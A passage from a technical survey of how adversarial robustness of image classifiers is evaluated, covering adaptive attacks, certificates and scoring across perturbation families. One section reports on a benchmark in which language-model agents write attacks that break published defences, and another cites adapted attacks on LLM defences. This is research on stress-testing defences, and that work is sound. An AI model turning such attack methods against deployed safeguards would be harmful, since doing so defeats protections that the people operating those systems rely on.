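2. They ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors by accident.
3. They plotted the model's scores along a random direction. The scores formed flat steps with sudden jumps between them, even for changes of less than 0.1%.
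4. They concluded that an attack needs the trend over a wider area. At each step, they therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255.
5. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The attack computes about two million gradients per image but is otherwise plain gradient ascent with the usual cross-entropy loss. The defence had also made the adversarial training ineffective, because the search used in training couldn't find the harmful perturbations either.

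A standard set of attacks reveals only part of this problem. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network by Xiao and colleagues to 18.5%, though this was probably not the same network.

### Why a fixed set of attacks loses force

A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but developers can adjust their models to it, even unintentionally. A developer who tries fifty versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest score under AutoAttack will tend to pick a version on which AutoAttack happens to work badly. The score then overstates robustness, just as a model's accuracy on its training data overstates its accuracy on new data.

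In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues compare an adaptive attack to the final test data. The evaluator therefore has to build the attack after the developer has settled every detail of the defence. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the evaluator needs a new attack.

A defence can also rely on patterns typical of the standard attacks. Roth and colleagues' detector, another of the thirteen defences, adds random noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the class scores shift too much. PGD tends to make the model unusually confident in the wrong answer, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation end so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the answer. The detector detects both patterns, and Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

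The evaluators instead took an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a perturbation that produced the same class scores as that picture. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none when the evaluators also averaged over the random noise. It had caught the standard attacks because they were predictable in a way unrelated to the harm they caused.

The evidence on AutoAttack is similar but second-hand. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature survey by a single researcher, reports that a later attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

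A developer can train on any family that the evaluator is known to use, so it helps to keep some families hidden. Gilmer and colleagues propose leaving some families out of training to simulate changes that nobody has thought of yet. They consider this more reliable than searching for the worst case in a norm ball, though still limited. The evaluator has to search the hidden families thoroughly, because randomly chosen settings miss most of the harmful changes. A family stays hidden only until the evaluator publishes it. One solution is to publish a fixed set for comparing models and choose a few more families for each model once its developer can no longer change the model.

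### What a certificate covers

A certificate proves that no change in a given perturbation set alters the model's answer on a given picture, so it avoids the problem of weak searches. But it covers only that set. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in every ℓp norm. A certificate for small ℓp noise therefore doesn't rule out that such a shift fools the model. Carlini and colleagues add that each certificate covers only the picture it was computed for, so certificates for test pictures don't guarantee robustness on new ones.

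A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. In the earlier linear example, the clean picture has a score of 0.5, and the classifier can certify its answer against ℓ2 noise of up to 0.5. An attacker moves all 10,000 inputs by 0.01, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1, and the score becomes −0.5. The answer is now wrong, but the altered picture is also 0.5 away from the boundary, so the classifier can certify the wrong answer against the same amount of noise. The clean picture's certificate is still valid, because the attacker's change was larger than the certificate covers. But a user who sees only the altered picture and its certificate can't tell that the answer is wrong.

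### Can AI agents write the attacks?

A 2020 evaluation of thirteen defences concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write them. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a budget, and has to return altered pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal value. The benchmark contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

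The agent works in four steps. It gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends that step into an iterative attack. In the first results, from March 2025, the agent that did best on the original code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. The single step worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. Most failures therefore happened while the agent was preparing the code, before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence had a misleading gradient, the agent never found the right fix.

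The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Original research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Of two models with almost the same score on the exercises, one can thus score more than twice as high as the other on real code. Halving a defence's accuracy is also easier than finding its true robustness. But these models date from 2025, and newer ones program much better, so the scores probably underestimate what agents can do now. In *Claudini*, AI agents even found new algorithms that outperformed existing ones at attacking language models.

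Agents are cheap enough to add to any evaluation. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. But a failed attempt may only mean that the agent couldn't get the code to run.

### What a report has to state

Carlini and colleagues recommend a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a long one full of near-duplicates. For a reader to see what the evaluation left out, the report also has to state:

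- what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and which real attacker or accident this represents
- every family tested, with its budget, the reason for that budget, and how well people recognise the altered pictures
- which families and attacks the developer used in training or in choosing between versions of the model
- the search for each family, including the loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and queries
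- accuracy on unaltered inputs and at several budgets
- the results of the sanity checks, including any that failed
- which attacks the evaluator designed for this particular model, and which of them didn't work
- which families fit the threat model but remain untested, and why

Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to release the code and the exact model they tested, so that other researchers can run the attacks the evaluation left out.

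## How to score a model against several families

Testing a model against several families gives one accuracy for each family, and often one for each budget as well. To rank models, the evaluator has to combine these figures into a score, and the choice of score can decide which model wins. Here is an invented example with two models and three families:

| | Noise | Warps | Fog | Average | Worst family |
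|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 25% | 35% | 45.0% | 25% |
| Model B | 45% | 42% | 40% | 42.3% | 40% |

Model A wins on the average and model B wins on the worst family.

The average also depends on which families the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds a second type of noise, so similar to the first that each model's accuracy is the same on both, A's average rises to 52.5% and B's to 43.0%. If the evaluator drops noise altogether, the averages are 30% for A and 41% for B, so B scores higher. The worst-family scores stay at 25% for A and 40% for B in both cases, but each depends entirely on one family, and without warps A's would be 35%. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) similarly points out that removing the worst test picture changes a worst-case measure, and that a mean depends on how the pictures were sampled.

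If the evaluator knows how often each kind of change occurs, the model's expected accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each kind, weighted by frequency. If warps and fog are equally common, Model A has the higher expected accuracy when noise makes up more than about 27% of the changes.

### Union accuracy

Union accuracy, the share of pictures that a model gets right under every family tested, can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single family. It may be far lower, because the model can fail on different pictures under different families. From the separate accuracies in the example, we can conclude only that union accuracy is between 0% and 25% for model A and between 0% and 40% for model B. If failures under the three families were independent, it would be 6.6% for A and 7.6% for B.

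In practice, failures often overlap. The largest network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned had 58.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, 78.2% under ℓ2 and 54.3% under ℓ∞. If the failures were independent, its union accuracy would be about 25%. It was 51.2%, so most images that failed under one norm also failed under another.

Adding a family that is nearly identical to one already tested hardly changes union accuracy. But adding a family can never raise it, so union accuracies from papers that test different families aren't comparable. *MultiRobustBench* also objects that if one attack is so strong that even the best model can only guess, every model's union accuracy is at or below chance, and the score provides little information about robustness to the other families.

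### Accuracy relative to a specialist

*MultiRobustBench* therefore compares each model's performance on an attack with that of networks trained for that attack. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, two kinds of JPEG-space noise, two kinds of warp, colour shifts, and changes limited by LPIPS, the estimate of human perception. Each type has 20 strengths, giving 180 attacks, and the unaltered pictures are one more test condition.

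For each attack P, let Acc*(P) be the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, averaged over three training runs. The competitiveness ratio (CR) of a model M has an average and a worst-case version:

CR_avg(M) = 100 · average over P of [ Acc(M, P) / Acc*(P) ]

CR_worst(M) = 100 · minimum over P of [ Acc(M, P) / Acc*(P) ]

A score of 100 means that the model matches the specialists. A model can score above 100 because the specialists are small networks. UAR, the score in the first version of ImageNet-UA, adds up the accuracies for an attack type before dividing, so it depends mostly on accuracy under mild attacks. If specialists reach 80% accuracy at a small budget and 20% at a large one, and a model reaches 72% and 4%, the model's UAR is 76, but its average CR is 55, the mean of 90 and 20.

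The ratio can also change the winner. In the invented example, suppose specialists reach 80% under noise, 50% under warps and 45% under fog:

| | Noise | Warps | Fog | CR_avg | CR_worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94 | 50 | 78 | 74 | 50 |
| Model B | 56 | 84 | 89 | 76 | 56 |

Model B now wins on the average too. Its worst family is noise, even though its plain accuracy is highest on that family, because a specialist does much better there.

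#### Better averages, and a worst case below chance

The real rankings also depend on the score. No model is among the top three on both:

| Model | Unaltered pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Best on CR_avg** | | |
| Meta Noise Generator, with extra data | 88.9% | 67.8 |
| ℓ2 training, with a million generated pictures | 91.8% | 65.4 |
| Meta Noise Generator | 81.5% | 63.5 |
| **Best on CR_worst** | | |
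| PAT with variation penalty | 72.5% | 3.3 |
| PAT | 71.6% | 3.0 |
| Manifold regularisation, no attacks in training | 72.1% | 2.5 |

(PAT is perceptual adversarial training. Manifold regularisation trains a network to react similarly to randomly altered copies of a picture.)

The researchers conclude that defences have improved on average, but that all 16 do worse than random guessing against their worst attack. The leader's CR_worst of 3.3 means that its accuracy under some attack is at most 3.3%, since no specialist exceeds 100%. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" gets 10% right under any attack, so its CR_worst would be at least 10.

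Warps were the hardest families. The best average ratio for any model was 38.5 against elastic warps and 50.4 against the other kind of warp, and neither score came from a model in the top three on CR_avg.

The choice of score also affects decisions about training. Training networks with PAT for more epochs generally raised CR_avg but lowered CR_worst, mainly because of elastic warps. Adding a million generated images raised CR_avg but left CR_worst about the same, or lowered it with ℓ2 training. A developer who looked only at CR_avg would have recommended both changes.

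#### Whether the strongest budgets are fair

The strongest attacks far exceed the usual budgets. ℓ∞ noise reaches 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, while ℓ2 noise reaches 2.5 compared with 0.5, and ℓ1 noise reaches 30 compared with 12. Only 18 of the 60 noise attacks stay within the usual limits. For the model with the best average, training covered only 16 of the 181 test conditions.

*MultiRobustBench* assumes that none of these changes alters an image's class, but its only evidence is sample images. ℓ∞ noise of size 0.1 is half of what Carlini and colleagues say makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. People can therefore probably still recognise many of the altered images, though they are unlikely to miss the noise.

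Dividing by the specialists' accuracy partly corrects for budgets that are too large, because an attack that destroyed the content of the pictures would make the specialist fail as well. At a ratio of 3.3, the specialist gets about thirty times as many pictures right as the model under test, so the altered pictures seem to contain enough information. However, most specialists outside the ℓp families were trained and tested against the same search. They may have learned to resist that search and not the whole family, which would make Acc* too high and every other model's ratio too low.

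The models' own accuracies are below chance, so this result doesn't depend on the specialists. But those accuracies are for the worst of 180 attacks, many of them much stronger than any the models were trained on, so they don't show that models fail this badly at the usual budgets. At those budgets, the network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned classified half of the pictures correctly under all three norms.

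#### The stability constant

The benchmark also measures how abruptly a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the specialist's error rate. The stability constant is

SC(M) = maximum of |Acc(M, P₁) − Acc(M, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

over all pairs in which training covered P₁, P₂ is any other attack in the test, and the two difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Lower is better.

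The denominator can be almost zero, which can inflate SC. The model with the best average has an SC of about 1,900. It would get this value if its accuracy differed by 19 points between two attacks whose difficulty differed by 0.01 points, or one test image in 10,000. Changing the 3-point limit generally made no difference, which suggests that pairs of attacks this close in difficulty determine the result.

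The constant also depends on what the model was trained on. Manifold regularisation has by far the lowest value, 1.75, because it was trained only on unaltered pictures and few attacks are close enough in difficulty to compare. The researchers therefore compare only models trained on the same families. Among those trained on ℓ∞ noise, the variation penalty gave the lowest constant, 1,801, against 2,310 for plain PGD training.

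### A curve instead of one budget

Most benchmarks use a single budget for each family. *RoBIC* (2021) called this budget arbitrary and noted that running a set of eleven attacks on every image takes too much computation for a benchmark. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) addresses both problems by measuring accuracy as a curve over all budgets and trying to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

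To draw the curve, the evaluator runs attacks that look for the smallest harmful perturbation of each picture. If d(x) is the smallest size found for picture x, the accuracy at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = the share of pictures with d(x) > ε

A picture the model already gets wrong has a distance of 0. One run of the attacks then gives the accuracy at every budget.

#### How close an attack comes to the best of a pool

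The method builds on *AttackBench* (2024), which compares attacks under the same limit on queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. Earlier papers had each shown their own attack to be the best, but with different settings and different amounts of computation. Suppose two attacks find these distances for four pictures that a model classifies correctly:

| Picture | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best of both |
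|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve, up to 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Optimality | 82% | 88% | 100% |

The last column is the attack frontier, the best result of the whole pool for each picture. The area under an accuracy curve equals the average distance, if any distance above the upper limit counts as that limit. The limit, ε_min, is the budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero, 1.0 in this case. The attack optimality index is

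AOI = ( ρ(0) · ε_min − area of the attack ) / ( ρ(0) · ε_min − area of the frontier )

For attack 1, this is (1 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.575), or 82%. Neither attack reaches the frontier alone, because the other attack finds a smaller perturbation on two pictures.

#### How to divide the queries

Running the entire pool at full length takes too many queries, so *Adversarial Frontiers* looks for a good selection. Its pool contains seven attack algorithms, all with separate runs aimed at the nine likeliest wrong classes and five of them also with random restarts. A single run may use up to 1,000 queries per picture. The selection works as follows:

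1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider giving one run more queries, in steps of 100.
3. Calculate how much each such change would raise the average AOI on 17 training models, and divide the gain by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total budget runs out or nothing helps.

For ℓ2 noise, the 4,000-query selection gives 1,000 queries to an attack called Alma, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,600 to versions of Auto-PGD that search for the smallest perturbation. The 8,000-query and 12,000-query selections only add to the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with a short test and extend it later.

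The researchers then tested the selections on 13 other defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. The table shows on how many of the 13 they matched or beat AutoAttack:

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget only, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The clearest gain is under ℓ2 noise, where 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences. AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per picture on these models at the usual budget alone. On an ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The new selection reduced it to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

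The comparison over whole curves somewhat favours the new method. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, which AutoAttack tests directly, it was still 0.2 points stronger on average.

#### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

The curves show how much a ranking can depend on the budget. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks under ℓ2 noise, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞ noise. Some of this movement is expected, because at very small budgets a ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under ℓ∞ noise, only one pair of defences changed order at budgets above the usual one.

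To rank defences by the whole curve, they define a defense optimality index (DOI). The defence frontier takes, for every picture, the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieves. The DOI divides the area under a model's curve by the area under this frontier. Because the areas are average distances, this amounts to

DOI(M) = average of d(x) for model M / average of the largest d(x) for any model

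Every model's DOI has the same denominator, so a new defence with a better curve can lower the other models' DOIs but can't change their order. A stronger attack can change the order, because it may shorten the distances for some models more than for others.

An average distance counts robustness at budgets that an attacker may never reach. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Maini and colleagues, trained on three norms, has 58.9% accuracy, while one by Wang, Pang and colleagues, trained on ℓ∞ noise, has 70.3%. Yet the first network has the slightly higher DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%, because its accuracy declines more slowly at larger budgets. If attackers can't exceed 0.5, the second is the better choice.

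The DOI also leaves open how to combine the norms. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranks the models separately for each one. The last two columns below combine its figures for four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network and training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 50.9 | 25.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 | 65.6 | 43.3 |
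| Maini and colleagues, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 57.7 | 45.6 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 62.7 | 50.1 |

Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, the network trained on ℓ1 noise has the best average score, and the one by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli has the highest worst score. So the invented example has a real counterpart, even when the scores no longer depend on the choice of budget.

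Both frontiers depend on which attacks are in their pools. An AOI of 99% means that a selection of attacks comes close to the best result from these seven algorithms, but that result may be far from the true worst case. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, which can miss harmful perturbations when the gradient is misleading, and it covers only norm-bounded noise. The researchers say the pool could include other attacks and families.

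They also suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new model's curve. This settles the comparison under these attacks, but it doesn't prove which model is more robust, because the older model's curve is also only an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it.

### Scores between the average and the worst case

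The same choice between average and worst case arises within a single perturbation set. A model may resist almost all the perturbations in it and fail on a few. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a score with an adjustable number q:

( average over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

At q = 1, this is the average loss over random perturbations, and as q grows it approaches the highest loss. Suppose 99 of 100 perturbations have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 10. The score is 0.2 at q = 1, 1.0 at q = 2, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100.

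For large q, rare perturbations with a high loss dominate the score, and random sampling usually misses them. Rice and colleagues instead draw a series of perturbations that favours high losses more and more strongly, and take the geometric mean of the losses. They compared three CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.03:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
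| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

(Average loss, so lower is better.)

The PGD-trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1, second at q = 10 and the best from q = 100 onward. Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below the loss PGD finds, so this score is still far from the worst case.

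Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a score that is easier to interpret. ProbAcc(ρ) is the share of pictures that the model gets right under at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations. At ρ = 0.01, a picture still counts as correct if one perturbation in 100 causes an error. They also designed a training method for this goal and tested it with ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

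| Training | Unaltered pictures | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 86.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their network leads by about six points at ρ = 0.01 and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but PGD fools it nearly every time. A network can therefore resist 99% of random perturbations and still fail against an attacker who searches for one that works.

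The linear example with 10,000 inputs shows why. Only 1% of random perturbations of length 1 lower the score by more than about 0.023, so the picture with a score of 0.5 still passes at ρ = 0.01 when the noise has a length of 21, even though a chosen perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to change the answer. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with normally distributed data. For any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0, the extra error that a linear classifier must make to be robust in this sense shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows.

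An evaluator could also apply the formula with q across families, though neither paper does so. In the invented example, model A has error rates of 25%, 75% and 65%, and model B has 55%, 58% and 60%. A scores lower at q = 1 (55.0 against 57.7), but B scores lower at q = 2 (57.7 against 59.1), so even a slight emphasis on the worse families reverses the order.

### Which score suits which purpose

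The right score depends on who or what chooses the change, which is part of the threat model:

| Situation | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| An attacker can try every family on each input and keep whatever works | Union accuracy |
| An attacker has to use one family for all inputs | Accuracy under the worst family |
| Changes happen by chance, at known rates | Average accuracy under random changes, weighted by those rates |
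| The same, but a model must rarely fail on any given input | ProbAcc with a small ρ |
| A researcher compares training methods across families of unequal difficulty | Competitiveness ratio, both average and worst |
| The budget is unknown and the family is norm-limited noise | The full curve, or the DOI if one number is necessary |

A worst-case score can't rank models if it drops to zero for all of them. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the non-random defences it tested had close to 0% robustness against adapted attacks with full access to the model. It adds that such defences may still have practical value. Presumably they could help against attackers with less access or skill, for example. To compare these defences, an evaluator would need a weaker attacker or a score that accounts for the attacker's effort.

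Readers may need a different score from the one an evaluator chose. They can use a table of accuracies by family and budget to calculate any weighted average or find the worst family. They can't calculate union accuracy from it, because that depends on which images failed under each attack. Evaluators who publish the result for every image and every attack let readers calculate all of these scores.
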